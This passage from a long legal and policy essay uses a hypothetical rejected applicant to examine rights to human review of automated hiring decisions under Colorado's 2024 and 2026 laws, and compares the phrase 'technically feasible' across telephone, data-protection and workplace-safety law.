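Green objects that review after a decision puts the burden on people who have already suffered the harm, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and that the remedy may come too late. In Dana's case, the employer might have bought a tool whose tenure predictions nobody had tested. If asked about them, the employer could answer that every applicant has a right to appeal. Perhaps ten of the 360 rejected applicants would appeal, a reviewer would confirm that the software's arithmetic was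 correct, and the untested predictions would continue to determine who got interviews.

Green wrote about government, and most of the paper's evidence concerns people judging an algorithm's predictions, so the argument applies less well to some kinds of appeal. A reviewer who corrects Dana's employment history, for example, is comparing a record with a document, which people can do quite well. Green also observes that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. This is a reason to have someone who has not seen the 71 make a fresh decision, rather than ask a reviewer whether 71 looks right. One improvement Green considers promising is to have people reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

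Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight fails easily and set out what would make it work. Organisations would have to assign the role deliberately, train people for it, and split it into layers. One person might correct individual outputs, while others monitored patterns across many cases and redesigned the system, and others enforced legal duties. Dana's reviewer would correct her experience value, and someone else would find out why the software was missing jobs. The framework came out of a research seminar and they have not tested it on employers, so it is a plausible design rather than evidence that oversight works. The Jobindex results are better evidence that oversight can sometimes work.

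Green proposes that an agency first justify using the tool at all, with evidence that any human oversight of it is effective, and then get public approval. Green does not want to abolish human oversight and leave decisions to algorithms. Private employers don't hold public votes on their software, but a law can require them to assess a tool before relying on it. Colorado's 2024 Act paired the appeal with such assessments, but its exemption for small employers would have removed the assessment requirement and kept the appeal, which is close to the arrangement Green warns about.

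Green's argument is strong against having a reviewer look at a score and decide whether to override it, but much weaker against corrections and fresh decisions. The worry about false security applies to all three, because even an excellent review helps only the people who ask for it, and an employer can still point to its appeals process when someone questions the tool.

### Evidence on appeals

An appeal differs from these experiments in ways that could change the result in either direction. The applicant can point to a particular mistake and supply new evidence, which should make errors easier to find. But the reviewer knows that the employer has already rejected the applicant, and reversing that decision means extra work and perhaps an awkward conversation with a colleague.

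Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems, eight times each. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which protections they offered. Offering human re-review after a rejection made job seekers about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Involving a human in the original decision raised that likelihood by about 27 points, nearly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 percent to 10 percent.

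Participants valued the appeal about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10 percent of qualified applicants or 30 percent. If they wanted appeals only to correct errors, they should have valued them more when errors were more common. Wang and colleagues think that applicants may value the procedure partly for its own sake, as a sign of respect, but they also note that people may doubt whether appeals work at a company whose software makes so many errors. Participants were told only that re-review was available, and nothing about its quality. An employer could therefore make its hiring process more attractive by advertising an appeal that never changes a decision, at least until applicants found out.

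People also tend to prefer a human reviewer to an automated one. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that a human seems easier to influence, which gives the person appealing a better chance of a favourable result. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. This preference is reasonable if Dana has a good explanation for a gap in her employment. Her employer has less reason to find it reassuring, because a reviewer who is open to persuasion may also respond to charm or a shared background. However, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who carried it out.

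None of this shows whether reviewers on appeal reach better decisions. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026), a paper on automating e-commerce appeals, reports on 27 real appeals, 19 of which ended with reviewers overturning the original decision. These were test cases for software, so the 70 percent overturn rate is weak evidence about appeals in general. The number of investigative steps is more useful, averaging 4.9 in the overturned cases and 2.0 in the others. Reviewers may simply have documented more when reversing a colleague. But if finding an error does take more work than confirming a decision, a tight time limit will push reviewers towards upholding rejections.

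In employment, there seem to be no published figures on how many rejected applicants ask for a human review of an automated decision, how often the reviewer changes the result, or whether the changes are right. Colorado's 2024 clause produced none because it never applied.

An experiment could fill part of the gap without waiting for a law. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing humans who work alone with humans who see an AI prediction, with and without the evidence behind it, and measuring decision time, correction rates and the severity of errors. For appeals, researchers could plant known mistakes, such as two missing jobs, in some rejected applications and leave others correct. Experienced recruiters would then review them all as appeals, with only half the recruiters seeing the original score. The researchers would compare how many planted mistakes each group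 corrected and how many sound rejections each overturned, which would show whether hiding the score improves reviews.

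## What "technically feasible" means

Suppose Dana appeals and her employer replies that human review is not technically feasible. Under Colorado's 2024 Act, which never took effect, a true statement to that effect would have ended her claim to a human reviewer, but the Act did not define the phrase. The employer could mean any of four things:

- Nobody could carry out the review by any existing means.
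- The employer cannot carry it out with its hiring system as built.
- The employer could not carry it out even after reasonable modifications, such as switching on record-keeping or arranging for the developer to export the data.
- The employer could carry it out, but only at an unacceptable cost.

Almost every review is technically feasible if the term means possible for someone, but many are not if it means possible with the system as built. Under the second meaning, Dana's employer could rule out a review by pointing to a screen that shows only her total and rank. A compromise is to ask whether reasonable modifications would make the review possible. Most people judge whether a change is reasonable partly by its price, so here a modification counts as reasonable if known methods allow it and the tool still works afterwards, whatever the price.

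What is technically feasible also depends on the date. If the employer deletes Dana's data in March and she appeals in April, it may be too late to recover them, but the employer could easily have saved them in February.

### Four hard cases

The answers also depend on the reviewer's task. This table covers reconstructing the score, which a reviewer must do to check the tool or isolate the effect of a correction.

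| Case | Possible for anyone? | Possible with the system as built? | Possible after reasonable modification? | Possible at acceptable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employer kept no inputs | Only if a copy survives elsewhere | No | Only if a copy survives elsewhere | Depends on the cost of recovering the copy |
| The developer refuses access | Yes | No | Yes, if a new contract counts as a modification | Depends on the developer's price |
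| 50,000 rejected applicants, two recruiters | Yes | Yes, for any one applicant | Yes | Not if most of them appeal |
| The developer retired the model | Only if someone archived it | No | Only if someone archived it | Depends on the cost of restoring it |

A fresh decision is much easier, because it needs only the application. If the employer has lost Dana's four values and her CV, she can send the CV again. Her test answers would be harder to replace, though she could take a new test.

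It would be odd to call a developer's refusal to give access a technical obstacle. The developer's computers could probably display Dana's four values in seconds, and only a contract or a claim of trade secrecy prevents this. Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), written for the state's 2026 law, a developer could withhold a trade secret but would still have to meet its statutory disclosure duties in a way that did not reveal it. In any case, a refusal blocks a fresh decision only if the developer also holds the application and won't release it.

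With 50,000 rejected applicants, the difficulty is the amount of work. At twenty minutes each, reviewing all of them would take 16,667 hours, or about four years for two recruiters each working 40 hours a week. But most people would probably not appeal. At the rate imagined earlier for Dana's employer, ten appeals per 360 rejections, there would be about 1,390 appeals. Reviewing them would take 463 hours, or about six weeks for two recruiters. The 2024 clause also applied the feasibility condition to each appeal separately, and any one of these reviews is easy, so the employer could claim that a review isn't feasible only if cost counts.

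Retiring a model matters less when the model is simple. Anyone who knew the weights could redo Dana's sum by hand. With a complex model, the developer would have to restore an archived copy, and if the developer had deleted the only copy, nobody could repeat the original calculation.

### The telephone rule

US telephone regulation has the most developed definition of "technically feasible". In 1996 Congress opened local telephone service to competition and required the established local companies to let competitors connect to their networks at any "technically feasible" point. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then had to define the phrase.

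The FCC defines a connection as technically feasible unless technical or operational concerns prevent it (47 CFR 51.5, 2014). Economic, accounting and billing concerns do not count, and a lack of space counts only if the space cannot be expanded. Whether a company would have to modify its equipment does not determine whether the connection is feasible. A company that refuses because a connection would make its network less reliable must prove specific and significant harm by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than showing that harm is more likely than not.

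In an order published in the Federal Register (1996), the FCC gave three reasons for excluding cost from technical feasibility. First, Congress had treated technical and economic limits separately elsewhere in the statute, for example by exempting some rural companies from "unduly economically burdensome" duties even where compliance was technically feasible. Second, a House committee had removed the words "economically reasonable" from a related provision because they might have kept parts of the network closed to competitors. Third, a competitor that wanted an expensive connection had to pay the established company for it, including a reasonable profit, so the established company would not lose money.

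Several parties had argued that "feasible" meant something different from "possible". The FCC cited a dictionary that treats the two words as synonyms. It contrasted them with "practical", a word Congress had used in another provision, which suggests what people ordinarily do. A connection could therefore be feasible even if it required using the equipment in a new way or changing it. The FCC added that most points in the old networks were not designed for competitors to connect to, so a duty limited to the existing design would often have defeated the law's purpose.

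The established company has to prove infeasibility because it has the information needed to assess it. Under other sections of *47 CFR Part 51*, a successful connection at one point is substantial evidence that connection is feasible at similar points in similar networks. The definition in section 51.5 had the same wording in 2026 as in 2014, but it may change because FCC (2026) refers to open proceedings on older interconnection rules.

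The FCC had earlier read the same phrase differently. In a 1991 order about blocking calls to 900 numbers, which charge callers a premium, it weighed technical considerations against economic ones. When telephone companies cited this order in 1996, the FCC replied that the new statute distinguished technical from economic considerations, and that in 1991 the local companies had paid most of the cost. Whether "technically feasible" includes cost has therefore depended partly on the rest of the statute and on who pays.

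### How far the telephone rule fits hiring

The burden of proof is the part of the FCC's approach that applies best to employment decisions. Dana cannot find out what her employer's tool stores or what the developer would provide on request, but her employer can ask. Colorado's 2024 Act did not assign this burden. The FCC's reason for assigning it to the company seems at least as strong when the other party is a job applicant rather than a rival telephone company.

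The treatment of modifications also fits, because if a hiring tool's existing design settled what was feasible, applicants would lose human review in the cases where they had the least insight into the decision. The rule on space also suggests that the two recruiters' workload would not make review infeasible if the employer could train a third person to help.

Evidence of past success would be useful because different employers often use the same tool, as some of pymetrics' clients did. If one client could retrieve an applicant's game results for a reviewer, another client using the same model would struggle to argue that retrieval was infeasible. Its contract might give it less access, but that is a commercial difference rather than a technical one.

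The exclusion of cost is harder to apply to hiring, because a competitor pays for its connection and Dana would pay nothing for her review. In this respect hiring is closer to the 1991 order. Colorado's legislature also left weaker evidence of its intent than Congress did, because the 2024 Act had no separate economic condition to contrast with the technical one. The Act did exempt small employers from some duties but not from the appeal, which suggests that the drafters considered the burden on those employers and decided they could bear it.

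### Other laws that use the idea

The FCC defined "technically feasible" more narrowly in a later rule against discrimination in access to broadband. According to the copy on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, the phrase means reasonably achievable, as shown by either demonstrated technological advances or the prior success of covered companies in similar circumstances. The rule defines "economically feasible" separately. The enforcement section in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires a company to demonstrate genuine issues of technical or economic feasibility by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) and provide supporting documents.

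This definition would suit rejected applicants less well than the telephone rule. The first employers to receive appeals could argue that no employer in their position had ever provided a human review, leaving applicants to rely on technological advances. Applicants might use those to show that an employer can store a tool's inputs, but they have little to do with whether a manager can read a CV. The burden of proof and the demand for documents would carry over to employment appeals without this problem.

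The EU's data protection law is more lenient about existing systems. Article 20(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have their data sent directly from one organisation to another "where technically feasible". Lexgo's *Data portability* explains that organisations must not create barriers to the transfer but have no duty to adopt or maintain compatible systems. Unlike a US telephone company, an organisation can therefore argue that a request is not feasible because its existing system cannot meet it.

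This leniency has limits. *The right to data portability* (Delcroix, 2017) quotes European regulators' examples of how an organisation might unlawfully hinder people from passing on their data, which include charging fees, deliberately obfuscating the data and a lack of interoperability. The last example is hard to reconcile with the freedom to keep incompatible systems, though perhaps the regulators distinguish between having an incompatible system and using it as an obstacle. Under the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016), an organisation that cannot transfer data directly must also explain the technical impediment to the person who asked.

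The comparison with hiring is weaker than the shared wording suggests. If a direct transfer is infeasible, the person can still obtain the data and pass them on, which is only less convenient. Dana would have no alternative if her employer refused every kind of human review. A lenient reading of feasibility would be more acceptable if it excused the employer only from reconstructing her score and she still received a fresh decision.

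US workplace-safety law separates technological feasibility from economic feasibility. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires standards for toxic substances that protect workers "to the extent feasible". Courts treat a standard as technologically feasible if the typical firm in an industry could meet it in most of its operations, even if the firm would have to develop new equipment. A standard is economically feasible if its cost would not threaten the industry as a whole, even if some firms might close. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), a case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court took "feasible" to mean "capable of being done" and held that the regulator did not have to show that the standard's benefits outweighed its costs.

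The regulator has to establish feasibility when it sets a standard. An employer that later breaks the standard can plead that compliance was infeasible in its own workplace, but it has to prove this. It also has to show that it protected its workers in another way, or that no other protection was feasible.

That last requirement would work well in hiring. An employer that proved it could not reconstruct Dana's score would then have to offer her a fresh decision or prove that this was infeasible too. The economic test suits hiring less well, because it protects workers' health and a regulator applies it to a whole industry after gathering evidence. A missed interview is a smaller harm, and Colorado's 2024 clause left each employer to make the first judgment about its own case. Still, having two separate tests makes it harder to assume that "technically" includes "economically".

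### The best reading of Colorado's 2024 clause

Together, these laws favour reading the 2024 clause to require any human review that the employer could carry out after reasonable modifications, regardless of cost. If cost counted, the word "technically" would add little, and the drafters used "feasible" without it elsewhere in the Act. If the clause required only the review that the system allows as built, each employer would set the extent of its own duty when it chose a tool. Requiring any review that anyone could possibly carry out might oblige an employer to hire specialists to recover deleted files from old disks, which the drafters cannot plausibly have intended.

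This reading isn't certain, because people often call a project infeasible when they mean that it costs too much, and the FCC once read the same phrase to include cost. The attorney general or a court might also have considered cost, especially for an employer facing thousands of appeals. The question no longer affects Colorado employers, because the 2026 law explicitly takes cost into account, but it would arise again if another legislature copied the 2024 wording.

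### The argument from impossibility

A simple argument for a feasibility limit is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Some human reviews are impossible, so the duty cannot apply to them.

The premise that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible is old. Philosophers express it as "ought implies can", and Roman lawyers had an equivalent maxim. It seems broadly right, and punishing an employer for failing to recover data that no longer exist would achieve little.

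But the premise does not cover reviews that are merely expensive, since an employer that could pay for a review is able to carry it out. Such an employer needs a separate argument that the cost is out of proportion to the benefit. An employer that cannot perform one particular act may also still owe something else, just as someone who loses a borrowed book can't return it but should still offer to replace it.

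In the worst case for Dana, her employer kept none of her four values, the developer has gone bankrupt and someone has deleted the model, so nobody will ever learn how the tool produced the 71. Her reviewer can still read her CV, compare it with the requirements of the job and decide whether to interview her, because a fresh decision can be based on the application without the score. The argument shows that reconstruction is impossible, but this doesn't rule out human review.

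Lawyers call a fresh decision de novo *review*, and the 2024 clause provided for an appeal against the decision, not an inquiry into the tool. The employer might still object that a fresh decision isn't a review, because the reviewer never examines how the first decision came about. The objection has some merit, since Dana would not learn whether the software dropped two of her jobs, and if it did, it would go on dropping other people's. But the August draft of the Colorado rules accepts a fresh decision as a substitute in an example about a tenant whom a tool has wrongly marked as unlikely to pay rent. If the landlord cannot correct the tool, the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence de novo. This is only modest support for reading the 2024 clause the same way, because the example concerns the 2026 law and the Colorado Department of Law revised the draft in October.

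A harder objection arises when the tool measures something that people cannot judge. No recruiter could reproduce a pymetrics score by looking at a list of reaction times. A reviewer would have to use other evidence, such as a CV or an interview, and so would apply a different standard from the one the other applicants faced. That may be unfair to those applicants, but the review is still possible. An employer that cannot explain in human terms what it wants from applicants also has a problem that goes beyond appeals.

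A fresh decision would sometimes be impossible, at least in part. Suppose an employer bases promotions on a tool that scores six months of recorded customer calls, and deletes the recordings afterwards. An employee who appeals can't recreate those calls. Her reviewer could talk to her manager and look at her sales figures, but couldn't reassess the evidence the tool used. Rejected job applicants will seldom face this problem, because an applicant who appeals can submit most of the same material again.

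With 50,000 applicants, each review might be possible alone but not all of them together. Two recruiters cannot read 50,000 applications in a month, but the employer can add reviewers or take longer. The difficulty is therefore cost and time, which the argument from impossibility does not address.

Under this argument, an employer need not reconstruct a score when the necessary data or model no longer exists, but it is seldom excused from having a person consider the application.

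### Infeasibility that the employer caused

Even when human review really is impossible, the employer may be at fault. Suppose someone promises to drive a friend to the airport on Friday and sells the car on Thursday. On Friday they cannot keep the promise, but they have still wronged the friend and should pay for a taxi. Contract law similarly tends to excuse a party when performance becomes impracticable through no fault of that party.

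Employers can be at fault to different degrees. One that deletes Dana's inputs after receiving her appeal has destroyed what it needs to answer it, and should not benefit from doing so. One that bought a tool knowing that it stored no inputs acted earlier, perhaps without thinking about appeals, but it could have foreseen the problem. One that asked the developer the right questions and received false answers has done little wrong.

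The choice of date makes the most difference here. If the test is what was feasible when Dana appealed, the employer that deleted her inputs afterwards has no excuse for failing to reconstruct her score, but the other two employers do. If the test is what was feasible when they chose and set up the tool, only the employer with the dishonest developer has an excuse. The earlier date is fairer, with an allowance for tools that employers bought before they knew about the duty. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) similarly asks that duties under the rules for the 2026 law begin no sooner than twelve months after the rules' final publication. Such a delay would make allowance for old systems without excusing new purchases.

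If employers could claim infeasibility because of how their system was built, they would also have a reason to buy opaque tools. Suppose one tool costs $12,000 a year and stores every applicant's inputs, and another costs $10,000 and stores nothing. An employer that chose the second would save $2,000 a year and, if missing inputs counted as infeasibility, would also avoid human review. The tool's developer could advertise that exemption as a selling point.

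There is no clear evidence that employers choose tools to avoid scrutiny, and many probably don't think about appeals when they buy software. Neglect would explain the missing search records at Barcelona Activa just as well. But a rule that excuses neglect gives employers no reason to correct it, so the excuse would be a bad one even if no employer deliberately exploited it.

Other duties can reduce the incentive to buy an opaque tool. Under the August draft of the Colorado rules, an employer that cannot explain how its tool influenced an adverse decision fails to meet its duty to inform the applicant. An opaque tool would put the employer in breach even if it saved money on reviews.

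An employer can fairly reply that it relies on developers for information about their tools. Ogletree Deakins, which advises employers, notes that they use this information to decide what to buy, and that stronger disclosure rules could help them compare tools. This is a good reason to put duties on developers too, but a weaker one for denying Dana a review. She had no part in the purchase, while the employer could ask for a guarantee of access in the contract and claim against a developer that broke it.

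### Whether a strict duty would deter useful tools

Business groups warn that demanding rules will discourage employers from using AI. *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that ambiguities in the 2026 law could discourage innovation and disrupt routine employment operations. Crenshaw describes some requirements in the October draft as operationally infeasible and objects that the Department of Law published no quantitative analysis of the rules' cost to businesses.

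Both groups represent companies that would bear the costs, so their warnings deserve some skepticism, but the request for a cost analysis is reasonable. CCIA's complaint is about uncertainty, and a strict definition can be clearer than a lenient one. For example, a telephone company has no reason to argue about cost if it knows that cost doesn't count.

The deterrence argument is stronger when the opaque tool is also the more accurate one. Suppose 100 qualified people apply to an employer. A complex tool that nobody can explain wrongly rejects 10 of them, and a simpler tool whose scores anyone can reconstruct wrongly rejects 15. If a strict duty leads the employer to choose the simpler tool, five more qualified people lose out. Appeals would have to reverse at least five of the 15 wrongful rejections to make up for this. If only 10 in 360 rejected people appeal, a reviewer would on average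 see fewer than one of the 15. Qualified applicants may appeal more often than others, but probably not often enough for appeals to reverse five rejections.

This is a serious objection to requiring employers to reconstruct and explain every score. It is much weaker against a duty to provide human review, because the employer could keep the complex tool and have someone make a fresh decision for each person who appealed. Record-keeping is also a separate burden, since an employer can store the inputs and version number of a model that nobody understands. These records would at least let a reviewer discover that the software had missed two of Dana's jobs.

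The remaining cost is paying reviewers for their time. An employer that bought a hiring tool because it could not read 50,000 applications can probably read the 1,390 that come back on appeal. If 20,000 came back, two recruiters would need more than a year and a half to review them. The employer could then fairly object to the cost, but the review would still be technically feasible.

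## Colorado's 2026 replacement: human review "to the extent commercially reasonable"

Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced Colorado's 2024 clause, gives rejected applicants a right to have a person meaningfully review and reconsider the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". This wording lets an employer with 20,000 appeals to answer cite cost as a defense, which the 2024 clause, on its best reading, did not allow. The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

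The legislature did not define that limit, but instructed the state's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, to adopt rules on the right to review by 1 January 2027. His Department of Law published a draft on 11 August and a revised draft on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. Weiser adopted the rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters that quotes the adopted text. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) also reports the adoption. Staney notes that the rules were not yet final in early December, so they are less settled than the statute.

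### When a tool "materially influences" a decision

An applicant has a right to review only if the hiring tool "materially influenced" the decision, which means its output was a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affected the outcome. Dana's 71 meets both conditions because her employer chose its 40 interviewees by rank. Incidental and clerical uses don't count.

In one respect the law covers more software than the 2024 Act did. Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*, a law firm's guide for employers, notes that the law is not limited to AI. It can cover any technology that processes personal data and computes an output to make, guide or assist a decision. A "kill question" about the right to work probably fell outside the 2024 Act but is probably covered by the 2026 law, since the software classifies the applicant and that classification ends the application.

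Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the Department of Law to confirm the opposite, arguing that a preset cutoff exercises no discretion. A person did choose the cutoff, but the statutory definition depends on how the output affects the decision and never mentions discretion. The legislature did exclude calculators, along with spreadsheets that require human analysis and use no machine learning. But the statute would still apply if Dana's employer did her sum in a spreadsheet after software had predicted her tenure.

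*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that the law also has no size threshold and applies to nonprofits. Whether the law protects people who live outside Colorado is less clear. Littler reads it as excluding applicants who are not Colorado residents. The definition of "consumer" lists "a job applicant who is a Colorado resident", but it also includes any individual whose access to an opportunity in Colorado a business evaluates. Under that wording, a Nebraskan who applies for a job in Denver has a decent claim to be covered. Littler's reading, however, has the advantage of giving effect to the word "resident".

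The hardest cases arise when a recruiter sees a score and then makes up her own mind. Under Rule 6.2 of the adopted rules, as Staney quotes it, an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. If the recruiter saw the score of 71, the employer has to produce evidence that it didn't materially influence the decision.

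To rebut the presumption, the employer can show that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information besides the score and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. The rules give the example of a hiring manager who examines work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. But if the manager simply picks the highest-ranked candidate and considers no other information, the employer cannot rebut it.

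The employer can also point to a decision that went against the tool's output. Such a decision is weak evidence of good judgment, because the professionals in the European experiment overrode the discriminatory AI no more often than the fair one.

An employer that rebuts the presumption owes the applicant neither an explanation nor a review, because the tool then falls outside the law. A careful human decision at the start can therefore remove the right to a human review afterwards, much as it does in the UK. Dana's employer couldn't rebut the presumption, since nobody read the 360 rejected applications. If the software sent the rejections without anyone looking at the scores, the presumption might not apply as worded, but it would be clear without it that the scores decided the outcome.

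The Department of Law considered making rebuttal harder. Its August draft offered two versions of the test. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, judged that "Standard No. 2" would make it easier for employers to show that a tool fell outside the Act, and Crenshaw reports that the Department chose that standard in October.

### What the employer must tell Dana and keep on file

Before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants about it, which it can do with a prominent link near the application form. After rejecting Dana, it has 30 days to send her the plain-language notice of its decision, which must also explain her rights. If she then asks for the further details, including the names of the tool and its developer, the employer has 15 days to answer, according to Staney.

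The Colorado Department of Law's August draft would have given the applicant more information than the statute does. It would have required the employer to disclose her score, the data behind it, and any inference that was a principal reason for the rejection, such as a prediction that she would soon leave. A notice that attributed the rejection to the employer's "internal standards or policies" would have been too vague.

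SIFMA's *Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a comment from the securities industry's trade association, argued that the provisions on scores and inferences exceeded the Department's authority. The October draft still treated a final score or rank as personal data that the employer must hand over on request. Crenshaw objected that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a proprietary model operates. That concern is fair for fraud detection, where the people being scored may be trying to evade it, but it is a poor reason to withhold Dana's score of 71, because Dana cannot work out four weights from one total.

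If the software missed two of Dana's jobs, she can have them added to her data. But the exemption from correction for "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations" plainly covers her total of 71 and arguably covers her experience value of 60. The correction right alone therefore doesn't oblige anyone to recalculate those numbers, and Dana needs the human review to seek a recalculation.

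The October draft also covered data that the employer doesn't hold. The employer would have had fifteen days to list every third party that possessed or controlled the relevant data, the categories each one held, and instructions for exercising rights there. This would have helped Dana if the developer had her extracted employment dates and the employer did not. Crenshaw thought employers could not trace every upstream supplier that quickly, and proposed giving them 45 days to name only the company that supplied the data directly.

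The employer must keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after the decision, or longer if another law requires it. The statute lists version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of significant fixes as examples, but does not mention applicants' inputs. A version number identifies the model that scored Dana, but recording it does not preserve the model or her four values. An employer might still need the inputs to prove that it handled her correction properly, but the statute does not settle this. Developers have a similar three-year duty, which covers version identifiers, changelogs and the update notices they send to customers.

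### What makes a review "meaningful"

Section 6-1-1705 entitles Dana to review and reconsideration "of the consequential decision". A reviewer who only confirms that the software added up her score correctly has not reconsidered whether she should get an interview. The 2024 clause left room for such a check to pass as human review, but the 2026 wording makes that much harder to defend, especially when read with the definition of "meaningful human review" at the start of the law.

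The definition requires a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. An HR assistant who can't add a candidate to the interview list doesn't qualify, even if they read the file carefully.

The reviewer must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence". For Dana this presumably means her CV and test answers, since the software derived the extracted values from them. The word "available" limits the duty to evidence that someone can still obtain. If the employer has lost Dana's four values but has her CV, the reviewer can satisfy this requirement by reading the CV.

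The statute requires reviewers to be trained but does not specify how much or in what. They must also not "default to the system output". This is the hardest requirement to verify from outside, because a reviewer who upholds 95 percent of rejections may be deferring to the tool, or the tool may usually be right.

Finally, the reviewer needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of inputs and the "principal factors used to generate the output". Because the law refers to categories of inputs, the reviewer must know that the tool uses employment dates, but not necessarily which dates it extracted from Dana's CV.

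"Principal factors" is more ambiguous. It could mean the factors the tool generally relies on, which for Dana's employer are skills, experience, a test and predicted tenure, or the factors that most affected her own score. The second reading better suits a review of one person's decision, but an employer may be unable to identify those factors without the developer's help. Developers must supply instructions for meaningful human review "where applicable". Under the August draft, those instructions "should" explain, as appropriate, how to determine the primary factors behind a specific output. The drafters used "must" for other developer duties, so this may have been only a recommendation. Either way, developers can withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets. Dana's reviewer might therefore know that predicted tenure counted but not that it made up a tenth of the score.

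Even without any rules, the statute would require an employer to ensure that its reviewer considered the primary evidence, understood the tool and did not simply defer to it. Crenshaw omits this half of the definition, describing the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and criticises the October draft for being more prescriptive.

The business groups have a better argument about who may be the reviewer. SIFMA argued that reviewers should qualify by competence and authority, not by belonging to a separate part of the organisation. The statute requires only an "individual designated by the deployer", who could be the recruiter who rejected Dana. SIFMA is probably right about the text, although employers would do well to choose someone else if another reviewer is available.

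### What counts as commercially reasonable

The 2026 law limits the whole opportunity for review to what is commercially reasonable. The 2024 clause applied its feasibility condition only to the human part of the appeal, so in this respect Dana is worse off under the new law. If no human review of her case is commercially reasonable, section 6-1-1705 leaves her with only the right to correct her data.

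The words "to the extent" soften this. The 2024 drafters wrote "if", which makes a duty either apply or not apply. "To the extent" suggests that an employer that can't reasonably provide a full review still owes whatever part of it it reasonably can. For example, an employer might be unable to pay a specialist to restore an old model and compare Dana with every other applicant, but still be able to have a manager read her CV for twenty minutes.

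The August draft listed technical feasibility among the factors for deciding what is commercially reasonable, but no factor was controlling, according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), a law firm's summary. An employer that proved a technical obstacle would therefore not automatically have won, and an applicant whose review was technically easy could still have lost because of the cost. Employers would presumably have argued about cost and capacity, and applicants about the harm they had suffered.

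Under Rule 7.7(E) of that draft, the employer had the burden of showing that a review was not commercially reasonable, much as a telephone company must prove infeasibility under the FCC's rule. An employer that claimed reviews were too expensive would have failed unless it could show what they cost.

The draft also presumed that review was reasonable where the decision was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. Losing a single interview rarely deprives anyone of food or housing, though work arguably counts as a basic need because it pays for both. The harm is also difficult to call irreversible, since Dana can apply elsewhere. A refusal of urgent medical treatment fits the words much better. A dismissed employee has a stronger case than a rejected applicant, particularly in a town with one large employer, but even dismissal is usually reversible. The presumption probably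 would not have helped applicants, but they would have lost little because the employer had the burden of proof anyway.

The adopted rules seem to keep some version of the factors. PYMNTS reports that the rules specify when companies can decline a request for human review, and a *Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor* article that Staney links to has the phrase "commercial reasonableness roadmap" in its headline. Neither description settles whether the employer still has the burden of proof, whether the presumption remains, or how much technical feasibility now counts. An employer planning to refuse reviews would need to check all three in the adopted text, because the August wording only indicates what the Department originally wanted.

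### Deadlines and the ban on automated help

The adopted rules kept the August draft's deadlines. The employer must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, as Staney reports. AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), a comment from a trade association for consumer lenders, noted that the draft's deadlines matched those in California's privacy law.

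If Dana's employer rejected her on Monday 4 January 2027 and used all the time allowed, her appeal would go like this:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Employer rejects Dana | 4 January |
| Last day for the employer's notice, and the day Dana asks for a review | 3 February |
| Last day to confirm her request | 13 February |
| Last day to finish the review | 20 March |

The whole process takes 75 days, and most employers will have finished interviewing long before then. An employer that wants useful reviews would send the notice with the rejection and hear appeals before interviews end.

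MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes another answer to this problem in the August draft, a requirement to stay the decision, where possible, until the review was complete. In lending or housing, a stay could stop a bank from closing an account during the review. Its effect for a job applicant is less clear, because suspending a rejection does not give her an interview. Perhaps the employer would have had to keep an interview place open for her. SIFMA argued that the Department had no authority to impose stays. Staney does not mention them among the adopted duties, so applicants may not get one.

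The adopted rules also keep the August draft's ban on the reviewer using automated decision-making technology to assist in the review. Staney quotes them as providing that AI "may not assist". An employer therefore can't answer an appeal by having a second tool score Dana's CV and a manager approve the result.

The ban may not cover every software tool. The statute's definition of automated decision-making technology excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or translate information. If the ban uses the same term, a reviewer might be allowed to have software translate a reference from Spanish, but not if the ban covers AI in general. Asking a chatbot whether Dana deserves an interview would break the rule on either reading.

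If the reviewer corrects Dana's employment history and a re-run of the tool then gives her a score of 77, the tool has arguably assisted in the review. The safest course is for the employer to re-run the tool as part of correcting her data and for the reviewer to decide separately, based on her CV. But the ban does not stop the reviewer from seeing her original score of 71 first.

### The cost of 10,000 rejections

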